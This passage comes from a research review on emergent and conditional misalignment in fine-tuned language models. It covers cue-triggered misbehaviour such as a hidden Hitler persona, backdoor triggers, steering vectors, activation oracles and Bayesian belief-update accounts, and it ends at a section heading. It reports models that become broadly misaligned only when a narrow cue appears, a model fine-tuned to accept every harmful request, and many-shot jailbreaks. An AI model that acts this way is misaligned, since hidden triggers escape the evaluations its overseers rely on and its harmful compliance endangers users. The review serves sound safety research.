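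The researchers call this conditional misalignment. A narrow cue sets off misbehaviour as broad as that seen in ordinary emergent misalignment. They found the same pattern with insecure code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with and without the cue.

| Model and training data | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
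| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Same | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Same | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Same | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

Mixing in a little harmless chat hid most of the misalignment without removing it. Training on harmless chat afterwards came much closer to removing it. The last row qualifies the earlier finding that training on insecure code is harmless when users request the code for a course, although the same cue produced only 0.3% misalignment in GPT-4o.

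### Could a constant push explain the cue?

These results do not necessarily require a shift that depends on the cue. Take the threshold model used earlier for unsafe advice, with a threshold of 5. Suppose that fine-tuning always adds 2.35 to the model's tendency to misbehave and that the coding prompt adds 1.9 in any model. The misalignment rates are then

$$\Phi(2.35-5)\approx 0.4\%,\qquad \Phi(1.9-5)\approx 0.1\%,\qquad \Phi(2.35+1.9-5)\approx 23\%$$

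for fine-tuning alone, the prompt alone and both together. These numbers were chosen to resemble the first row of the table, but they show that a constant push can remain invisible until a prompt adds to it.

There is some evidence that a shift can persist on ordinary prompts without changing behaviour. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They also fine-tuned six models on bad advice mixed half and half with ordinary chat, and only one showed emergent misalignment. They then gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on an innocuous prompt. In one example, the oracle correctly identified risky financial advice as the subject of the training. So something about the bad advice was still active on an unrelated prompt, though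 it may not have been a persona direction.

A constant vector also fails to explain another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, which used data from a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization" and "inductive backdoors". The dataset has 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all ask for the answer in the same unusual format. GPT-4.1 trained on these data normally identifies as ChatGPT, but when a prompt asks for that format, it adopts the Hitler persona and becomes broadly misaligned. Liking Wagner isn't enough to identify anyone, so the model has to infer the persona from many small clues and also confine it to prompts that ask for that format.

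Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by inoculation prompting, adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When they then asked for the special format without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in some models. The same system prompts had no consistent effect on the models trained without inoculation. The prompts therefore got their effect from inoculation training, and did not simply add an effect of their own to that of a constant vector.

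A rank-one weight change could make the shift depend on the cue while still using a single direction. Suppose the layer's input is $(10, 0)$ on ordinary prompts and $(10, 3)$ when the cue is present. An update $ba^\top$ with $a=(0,\tfrac13)$ adds nothing on ordinary prompts and adds $b$ when the cue is present. The vector $b$ could point in the same persona direction as in ordinary emergent misalignment, but the shift would no longer be constant. Harmless examples in the training mix encourage this solution, because any shift that makes ordinary answers worse raises the loss on those examples.

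A constant vector might still produce conditional misalignment through attention, as in the risk backdoor, where a vector at the last token apparently made the model check for a trigger. The published experiments measure only behaviour. Researchers could train one vector on the mixed data and see whether it produces conditional misalignment. They could also measure how activations shift with and without the cue in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model in which Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the results for mixed data. Dubiński and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues as showing that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, and take this as evidence for separate unconditional and conditional components. But conditional misalignment is itself broad once the cue appears, so the distinction between broad and narrow misalignment is not the same as the one between unconditional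 and conditional misalignment.

Research on planted triggers suggests that looking only along a known direction could miss a trigger's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that nine Latin tokens switch from English to French. The trigger's signal travels through a subspace that the model does not ordinarily use to process language identity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that some of the attention heads involved also handle ordinary French and German. Both findings can be true if shared heads carry the trigger's signal in separate dimensions. But the developers planted these triggers in pretraining, and a cue learned in fine-tuning may work differently.

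### Facts about many people

One vector can give one codename a meaning, but a dataset about many people requires a different change for each name. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. The data stated where each person lived but gave the language of only a fifth of them. They tested whether the models could infer the language of the others. To conclude that Raul speaks French, a model had to combine Raul's home in Paris with a pattern it had seen only in other people.

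The researchers ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, five cities and five languages, with 0 as the top rank. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for all five models. They then tried four sets of arbitrary pairings, such as cities with the wrong languages or countries with programming languages. A model that guessed at random among the five answers of the right kind would average 2. The models beat that average in 17 of 20 cases, though sometimes only slightly. They had learned associations that could not have come from pretraining, and applied these to new names.

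Huang and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single, simplified attention layer. If the name *s* and the relation *r* (such as "speaks") receive equal attention, the score for answer *a* is

$$f(a)=W(a,s)+W(a,r).$$

Each name therefore contributes its own fixed vector of scores, a column of *W*. Training on Raul's city also changes the scores for Raul's language because of how the model stores *W*. A transformer has separate output and value matrices, with $W=W_OW_V^\top$. Merging them into one matrix does not change which functions the layer can compute. In the experiments, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

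Gradient descent favours different solutions in the two cases. With one merged matrix, it tends towards the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, it tends towards the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. A two-by-two example shows the difference:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows stand for city and language. The first column is a person for whom the data give both, and the second is a person with an unknown language score *x*. The squared Frobenius norm is $3+x^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the merged version learns nothing about the missing language. The squared nuclear norm is

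$$(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2=3+x^2+2|x-1|.$$

This is 5 at $x=0$ but only 4 at $x=1$, where the two columns are identical. Filling in the missing fact lets one pattern describe both people. If there are four people with an unknown language for each person with a known one, the same calculation gives $x=0.5$. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the correct answer beats each wrong one by at least

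$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\,1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people with known and unknown implications for each pairing. The preference for a shared pattern doesn't depend on whether the pattern makes sense, so the same process produces both correct inferences and false ones. The proof covers only the simplified layer, and it is uncertain how much of the behaviour of a full language model it explains.

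A dictionary of vectors, one for each name, could reproduce the real pairings in a frozen model. A vector that makes "Raul" resemble a Parisian would be enough, because pretraining already links Paris with French. The arbitrary pairings are harder because, if each name has its own vector and the weights are frozen, training on Alice's pairing cannot affect Raul's. A vector shared by all the names would have to encode all five pairings and make the model choose the right one for each name. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang, Engels and colleagues tried this, which would test the vector account more strictly than one city with one codename.

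Longer chains of facts are a weaker test of a constant vector, because ordinary fine-tuning itself often fails on them. Huang and colleagues cite negative results on reasoning that combines several facts stored in the weights, and on the reversal curse, in which a model learns that A is B but not that B is A. The one-layer model also learns directly that names with one property tend to have the other, without the usual two steps of looking up Raul's city and then that city's language.

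Bas and Novak (2025) suggest a more general limit in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They extracted vectors for 50 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with telling the model in a prompt what to be. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering struggles to inject knowledge. But the high score for prompting shows that the model already knew enough about these people, so the vectors must have failed to make it use that knowledge. Each vector was an average based on five prompts for the behaviour and five against it, and trained vectors might have worked better.

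### Vectors that read activations

Trained vectors can also do something much less like a simple concept. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues receive a question in ordinary language, preceded by placeholder tokens. The researchers take an activation *v* from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder, after rescaling:

$$h'=h+\|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

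The oracle is trained with LoRA on about a million examples. Given only the activations, it predicts nearby text, classifies a passage or answers questions about a system prompt. It can then reveal information that another model learned in fine-tuning, although its own training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

The LessWrong post *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes the same training with constant vectors in place of the LoRA. The experimenter put one vector of 4,096 numbers after the attention and another after the MLP in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. That makes about 295,000 trainable numbers, compared with about 175 million in the LoRA. The vectors came close to the LoRA on Taboo, in which the oracle must find a secret word that another model hints at but never says. They did much worse on PersonaQA, which asks for biographical facts that another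 model learned in fine-tuning. Their accuracy on open-ended PersonaQA questions was 6.8%, or 11.5% when the experimenter primed the other model before collecting its activations. Removing the trained vectors reduced performance to chance.

The vectors are the same for every question, but the right answer depends on the question and on the activations supplied. The model must therefore use its frozen weights to interpret the activations, while the vectors put it into a state in which it does so. Another LessWrong post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, reports that vectors at each layer can make Qwen3-4B-Base behave like an assistant. The steered model came close to the instruction-tuned model's performance on a simple test, though the experimenter warns that the scores do not fully match the experience of using the steered model.

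A behaviour that a constant vector reproduces may still be complex, and the vector may represent more than one concept. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes as much storage as more than a thousand words of text. A model could hardly use all of that capacity, but the vector could act more like a detailed instruction than a single word. Hewitt and colleagues' made-up words are a milder example, since long descriptions reproduced their effects much better than one-word synonyms did.

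A constant vector can have effects that depend on the prompt even at the last layer, where no attention or MLP follows. Sinii and colleagues note that its effect on a token's probability depends on how likely the token already was. If a vector raises a token's score by 3 and leaves the others alone, a probability of 1% becomes about 17%, but a probability of one in a million becomes only 20 in a million. The same vector can therefore make a word common at the start of an answer and leave it rare elsewhere. This selectivity has limits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the word "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector when the model always chose its most likely next token. The researchers suggest that the vector also disturbed later steps because it was still being added after the first word.

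The vectors may have done poorly on PersonaQA because they had too little capacity, since the LoRA had about 600 times as many trainable parameters. The poor results therefore do not prove that the task needs a shift that varies with the input. A LoRA with only 295,000 parameters would be a fairer comparison.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as people looking for its mechanism assume. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. Bad advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 good examples seemed to reverse this. Further training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, more bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

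The difference in length explains the apparent immunity and much of the quick recovery, but not the original misalignment. Rao and colleagues say that the effect exists but is less robust than earlier work suggested. In steering studies too, a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers may partly represent length if the misaligned answers are systematically shorter.

They also failed to confirm a proposed internal sign of misalignment, a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA's weights during training. They saw one such turn at about step 200, but misalignment did not rise with it, and later phases of training had many turns. This counts against using the turn to detect misalignment, but it has little bearing on persona directions, which lie in the model's activations rather than its weights.

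*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* raises the broader problem of weak replication. The study trained models on secure and insecure code and compared their completions of 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. It reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of the twelve open models, two were consistently misaligned and three showed the effect with only one of two random seeds. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. Most studies of directions use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, where insecure code has little effect.

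The best reply comes from the same study, where bad medical advice misaligned all twelve models and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The paper also cites a result on Qwen3-32B, where insecure code caused no misalignment and medical data caused about 42%. So the effect is common in open models but depends heavily on the data. Bad medical advice is already close to the test's questions about safety and harm, which can make the misalignment less surprising, but seven of the twelve models also became less truthful on a separate test of common misconceptions.

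Another reply is that some of the models that seemed unaffected may be conditionally misaligned. The 240 sentences contain no coding cues, so these models might still have failed a test that resembled their training data. The study's own results on early stopping offer a hint of this. An early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B seemed aligned on the ordinary test but behaved like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts. But the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as one trained on secure code.

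Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct give mixed evidence for a persona direction. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace made no difference. An artefact of answer length or of the judge would be unlikely to depend on that particular subspace. But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked the learning itself and not just its generalization. Nadaf also could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. Training on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the teaching version produced 4.5% to 8.0%. In models of this size, the evidence for a persona direction therefore comes mainly from fine-tuning on bad advice.

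## Can adding a vector count as updating a belief?

A steering vector changes a model's activations, so to compare it with a belief update, which changes probabilities, we have to specify exactly which probabilities fine-tuning is supposed to change. The belief-update account takes its standard form from Bayesian statistics. Under one assumption about how models store concepts, adding a constant vector produces an update of that form.

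### A mixture over hidden variables

Suppose a hidden variable *z*, such as who is writing or when, affects how a text continues. A model that is uncertain about *z* can predict the output *y* for a prompt *x* by averaging over the possibilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The first factor is the prediction for a known *z*, and the second is the probability of that *z* given the prompt. In the strict version of the belief-update account, fine-tuning changes only the second factor. Training on insecure code would then raise the probability that the assistant is malicious, without teaching the model anything new about how malicious people talk.

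The size of the change is easiest to calculate in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. Log odds of 0 mean that two possibilities are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the training data *D* consist of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(z_1\mid D)}{p(z_0\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_0)}+\sum_i\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,z_1)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,z_0)}.$$

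The first term on the right is the prior, and each example adds its log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $z_1$ predicts the answer than $z_0$ does. The formula assumes that the examples are independent once *z* is fixed and that the training prompts alone carry no information about *z*. The total is the posterior, which becomes the prior for later prompts, and each of those adds its own term. Marks and colleagues cite a model that others had trained to use archaic bird names and that later gave the number of US states as 38. The bird names are evidence about the date, and the date affects many other answers.

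The sum is far too large if applied literally to emergent misalignment. Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to write a given insecure answer. Each example adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so three examples raise a prior of 0.001 to about 0.5. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, and it still gave aligned answers to most of their questions.

One way to reconcile the two is to add a third possibility, an assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal. This assistant predicts the training answers as well as a malicious one does, so the data cannot change the odds between them. If the priors were, to invent some numbers, 0.001 for the malicious assistant, 0.004 for the otherwise normal one and 0.995 for a careful one, long training would rule out the careful assistant and leave 20% for the malicious one and 80% for the otherwise normal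 one. The amount of misalignment could therefore depend more on the priors than on the number of examples. Another way is to drop the assumption that the examples are independent, since whatever explains one insecure answer in a dataset probably explains the others too.

### From prompts to training

Researchers first applied this formalism to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most likely next word. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography. A model must infer the concept to predict later sentences, and it can use the same ability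 to find what the examples in a prompt have in common.

In their analysis, *n* examples multiply the weight of a wrong concept *θ*, relative to the right one $\theta^*$, by

$$\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big),\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, the weights of the wrong concepts shrink exponentially and the model in effect selects the right one. The proof assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state produces each token. It also assumes that the model has learned this mixture perfectly and that the mixture includes the prompt's concept. Each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi",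 which few biographies would contain.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from prompts. But larger networks learned better from prompts even when their pretraining loss was no lower. The theory cannot explain this, because it describes only the distribution of the text.

Fine-tuning changes weights, so it needs a further argument. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether it changes only the prior. They modelled the probability of the next example after *n* examples of the same task as

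$$\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{Kn+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho_m$ is the prior probability of task *m*, $P_m$ is the probability that task *m* gives to such an example, and *K* measures how much the model learns from each example. If fine-tuning only updates a belief, it should change the $\rho_m$ and leave the $P_m$ unchanged.

In one study, small models were pretrained on five artificial tasks and fine-tuned on one. A little fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but had little effect on the models' knowledge of each task, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before their prior changed. Preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed the models' knowledge of every task, including the preferred one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviours than the base model, but enough examples in the prompt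 brought these behaviours back. So a change of prior describes light supervised fine-tuning fairly well, but preference training less well.

The good fit is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than it seems, because curves that don't involve hidden tasks fit about as well. On seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. The Bayesian curve did predict best in the artificial setting when fitted to only the first 5% of the data (0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law). Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

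In the persona selection model, pretraining likewise provides a prior over personas, and the training examples are evidence that updates it. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a later conversation can shift it again. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts that contain a long series of harmful requests and compliant replies. In their explanation, the replies are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

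Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities, is somewhat too strong. In its favour, they point out that system prompts, examples in a prompt and training data all move models along the same persona vectors. Against it, they describe an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's sentence about a coin toss. Heads would give the assistant a probability puzzle, and tails would have it plan a mass poisoning. The model put 88% on heads and 1% on tails. Across 50 variations, it favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model stayed near even odds. Learning more about the assistant's character is no reason to expect coins to land in its favour, so the training must have changed something else as well.

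Emergent misalignment may also involve more than a change in probabilities. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training on harmful data also damages the personas. Part of its evidence is that when the models answered questionnaires while playing various characters, the characters became cruder and less distinct. Such damage changes the first factor in the mixture formula. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be.

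### From a vector to log odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect steering to the same formula. Let *c* be a concept, such as a particular persona, and *c′* its absence. Suppose the model represents the concept linearly, so that a weighted sum of the activations *v* at some layer gives its log odds:

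$$\log\frac{p(c\mid v)}{p(c'\mid v)}=w\cdot v+k.$$

Adding *m* units of a direction *d* changes this to

$$w\cdot(v+md)+k=(w\cdot v+k)+m\,(w\cdot d).$$

The last term does not depend on *v*, so steering adds the same amount to the log odds on every prompt. That amount is *am*, where $a=w\cdot d$. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular, so that steering towards one has little effect on the others.

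The shift is called a change in the concept's prior because it is the same for every input. But in a model with only two possibilities, calling it a change in the prior rather than new evidence is partly a matter of convention, because a shift of +3 has the same effect as one extra piece of evidence that is 20 times as likely if *c* is true as if it is false.

Examples in the prompt add evidence of their own. *N* independent examples would contribute an amount proportional to *N*, but earlier studies of long prompts had found slower growth, so the researchers used a power of *N*:

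$$\text{log odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here *b* is the log odds without examples or steering, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α* is a discount for repetition.

### One shift, different effects

Suppose the probability that the assistant is reckless starts at 0.01, which is −4.6 in log odds, and a vector adds 3 to the log odds. A neutral prompt adds nothing, while other prompts may contain evidence for or against recklessness.

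| Evidence in the prompt | Probability without the vector | Probability with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| +2 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| −3 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

The same vector adds 16 percentage points on the neutral prompt, 53 on the suggestive one and 1 on the reassuring one. A constant shift can therefore produce behaviour that depends on the prompt.

This extends the earlier threshold calculation for misalignment that appears only with a cue, by treating the cue as evidence about the speaker. It works only for cues that already pointed towards the persona before training. Mentioning a fishing trip is hardly evidence of malice, yet it brought out misalignment in the model that Dubiński and colleagues had trained on poisonous fish recipes. To explain that result, the belief-update account needs a more specific hypothesis, such as an assistant that is malicious only when the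 topic is the sea. A constant shift towards general malice would not represent that hypothesis.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined training with prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, then added a system prompt that told the model either to refuse or to accept them.

| System prompt | Requests accepted before training (%) | Requests accepted after training (%) |
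|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1 | 100.0 |

A constant shift fits this table. For example, if we start at −8, add 16 for the training, subtract 9 for the refusal prompt and add 9.2 for the other prompt, we reproduce all six rates to within one percentage point. But the test is weak, because four of the rates are at 0% or 100%, where many different values would fit.

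Other results from the same study suggest that a single probability for "the assistant" is too simple. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models with 15 different system prompts and measured how far each learned behaviour spread to other prompts. Behaviours spread less when the training prompt had put the original model in a state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. To explain this, a belief-update account would need one variable for the assistant in general and others for the assistant under particular prompts.

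### How well the formula predicts steering

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona has a dataset of 1,000 questions that ask the model whether it would make a given statement. The persona would answer "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely would not help.

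They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 of the persona's answers as examples while steering it at one layer with a difference-of-means vector. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged over 100 random sets of examples, which gave 725 averages per persona. They fitted the formula's four parameters to these averages, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, and predicted the results for those strengths. The correlation between the predictions and the model's behaviour averaged 0.98 across the five personas.

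The formula also predicts how many examples it takes before the persona's answer becomes the more likely one. Setting the log odds to zero gives

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the earlier starting probability of 0.01, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the crossing point is about 21 examples without steering and about 3 with a shift of +3. In the real data, predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.97. If fine-tuning adds such a shift, a fine-tuned model that looks almost normal on neutral prompts could still need far fewer examples to reach the crossing point than the original model.

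The formula did about as well on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. For personas that the models already favoured, such as one with an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. These figures are less impressive than they look, because correlation tends to be high when many values lie close to 0 or 1, and most of the steering strengths left out of the fitting lay between strengths that were included. Still, four numbers summarize hundreds of averages well. If examples and steering had affected the model in unrelated ways, their effects would not have added up.

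Steering changed the log odds linearly only from about −3 to 3 times the vector for the first three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond this range, the answers drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after many examples of the persona's answers. Log odds have no upper limit, so adding a vector can represent only moderate changes of belief. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. The formula also covers only concepts that are either true or false, so representing a choice among many personas would need several directions.

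None of these experiments involved fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues provide an indirect check, because they measured bad advice both inside and outside the training field. If fine-tuning adds the same shift on every prompt, and the rate of bad advice equals the persona's probability, the log odds of bad advice in the two fields should always differ by the same amount. Mukherjee and colleagues plotted the rates on the inverse normal scale instead, where a constant difference in log odds gives a slope below 1 if bad advice is rarer outside the training field. For example, if the odds of bad advice are 20 times lower outside the field, a rise from 10% to 90% inside it corresponds to a rise from 0.5% to 31% outside, a slope of about 0.8.

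Some of the results are close to what a constant shift would produce. The slope was 0.82 from medical to sports advice in OLMo-3-7B, and 0.77 from medical advice to cybersecurity in Qwen2.5-7B. But the slope from sports to medical advice in OLMo was only 0.16, which is much too low for a constant shift. A constant shift also gives the same line whichever layers the training changes, which fits the sycophancy results but not the unsafe advice results.

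### Support, rivalry and implementation

Bigelow and colleagues relate their work to the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr described in 1982. Marr's computational level specifies what problem a system solves and what counts as a correct answer. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry them out. For a cash register, the computation is addition, the algorithm might be adding decimal digits from right to left, and the parts might be gears or transistors.

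The belief-update account is mainly a claim about what the model computes, whereas the vector account describes how the model represents the change. In a neural network, such a representation lies somewhere between Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels. Because the accounts describe different levels, they can both be true, and a successful steering experiment is not enough to choose between them.

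Vector results support the belief-update account only if they are more likely when fine-tuning updates beliefs than when it does not. Reproducing the new behaviour with a vector isn't enough, because Drake and Eberstadt's shortcut explanation predicts that too. Better evidence would be a larger shift from the same number of training examples when those examples are stronger evidence for the persona.

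The vector and belief accounts conflict when they predict different results from the same training run. If the number lists in subliminal learning were not evidence in any sense, only the vector account would predict that the trait carries over. The accounts would also conflict if changing what the data implied about the speaker changed the model's behaviour but not the shift.

For a vector to implement a belief update, the model's position along the vector's direction must match its log odds for the hypothesis, and evidence of known strength must move it by the corresponding distance. Artificially moving the model along that direction must also change all the behaviour that depends on the belief, including answers to questions unlike those used to find the vector. Arora and colleagues' method could estimate how much fine-tuning changed the prior by comparing the number of examples the model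 needs before and after training. Bigelow and colleagues' method could estimate how much a given movement along the vector should change the prior. If the vector implements the update, the two estimates should agree, but neither study made both measurements.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to such a correspondence for evidence in a prompt. It writes a model's hidden state as a weighted sum of vectors for three personas and interprets the weights as the model's belief about which persona is speaking. After demonstrations of one persona, that persona's weight reached 0.96 on average. The weights add up to 1, but the fitting procedure allows negative values, so they need not be probabilities. Nobody knows what prior a pretrained model has, so the weights also can't be compared with an ideal posterior.

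### Is "belief" only a redescription?

Any change in behaviour can be written as a change in log odds. If training raises the rate of reckless answers from $p_0$ to $p_1$, one can always calculate

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and call it an update, whatever caused it. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector made a model more likely to begin its answers with "To", but it would explain nothing to add that the model had changed its beliefs.

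Bigelow and colleagues' formula is open to this objection because it sets the probability of the persona equal to the probability of the persona's answer. Without the Bayesian vocabulary, it is a logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples. Anything that added steadily to the score of the right answer would fit it equally well. Describing the change as a belief update adds something only if it lets us make a prediction that we couldn't make from the regression alone.

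One such prediction is that more diagnostic evidence should change beliefs more. Suppose a malicious assistant puts a security hole in half of its answers and a careful one does so in 5% of them. An insecure answer then adds log 10, or 2.3, to the log odds of malice. If the careful assistant made the mistake 25% of the time, the same answer would add only 0.7. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies models playing games and compares each change in a model's log odds with the log-likelihood ratio of what the model has just observed. It does this for both the beliefs the model states and those that a linear probe reads from its activations. Bigelow and colleagues varied only the number of examples, and every example favoured the persona. Narcissism was slower than the other personas to respond to both examples and steering. They suggest this may reflect weaker evidence, but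 they did not measure the strength of the evidence separately.

Beliefs should also respond to alternative explanations. If the user has asked for a security hole, a careful assistant and a malicious one might both supply it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the answer is not evidence of malice, even if the code is identical to insecure code that nobody requested. A regression on the number of insecure answers would predict the same effect whether or not the user had asked. But a prompt can also change the gradient for other reasons, so a weaker effect after such a request is not enough to show that the model has discounted the evidence.

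The effect of the prior is harder to test, because researchers usually estimate the prior from the same behaviour they want to explain. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, fitted *b* along with the other parameters. A stricter test would measure the probabilities the original model assigns to a reckless assistant, a sarcastic one and one with a narrow bad habit, and then use them to predict which of the three a dataset will elicit.

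A further requirement applies when a model receives its own outputs as new data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses martingale conditions, which say that a model's probabilities should not change on average in this situation. If $\theta_n$ is the model's set of probabilities after *n* of its own outputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+1}\mid\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n]=\theta_n.$$

Individual outputs can move the model's probabilities up or down, but a predictable drift would mean the model was updating on its own guesses as if they were evidence about the world. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered answers should leave its beliefs unchanged on average.

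Language models only partly meet such standards with evidence in a prompt. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) cites results in which trained transformers maintain and update a posterior over the hidden process that generated their data. General-purpose models did much worse in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which gave them hypotheses, priors and experimental results. When they answered without reasoning first, their probabilities soon departed from the correct ones, and they ended up giving the true hypothesis a probability over 30 percentage points too low. Reasoning helped every model in a version of Twenty Questions. These failures do not carry over directly to fine-tuning, where gradient descent does the updating, so a model that handles evidence badly in a prompt might still end training with probabilities close to the right ones.

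## Which experiments separate belief updating from optimization side effects?

One could fine-tune models on the same bad examples with and without an innocent explanation. Under the belief-update account, the explanation should largely prevent broad misalignment if it makes the examples poor evidence of bad character. Under the accumulation account, similar text should produce similar side effects, unless the extra words happen to change the weight updates. To get a prediction from the vector account, someone must first measure whether steering along the persona direction still makes the bad answers easier to predict when the explanation is included.

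In the original test, Betley and colleagues used an educational version of the insecure code, in which users requested the code for a security course. This version caused little broad misalignment. Nadaf concludes that "whatever the fine-tune installs, it is not the code".

Later results were less clear. Nadaf cites a study of open models by Dickson (2025), in which fine-tuning on educational code left models more misaligned than before, but less so than fine-tuning on insecure code did. In GPT-4.1, mentioning a class could bring the misalignment back, and in Nadaf's own models the educational version did no better than the insecure one. The evidence that an innocent explanation prevents misalignment therefore comes mainly from the original experiment and from a training method that generalizes it.

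### Prompts that ask for the bad behaviour

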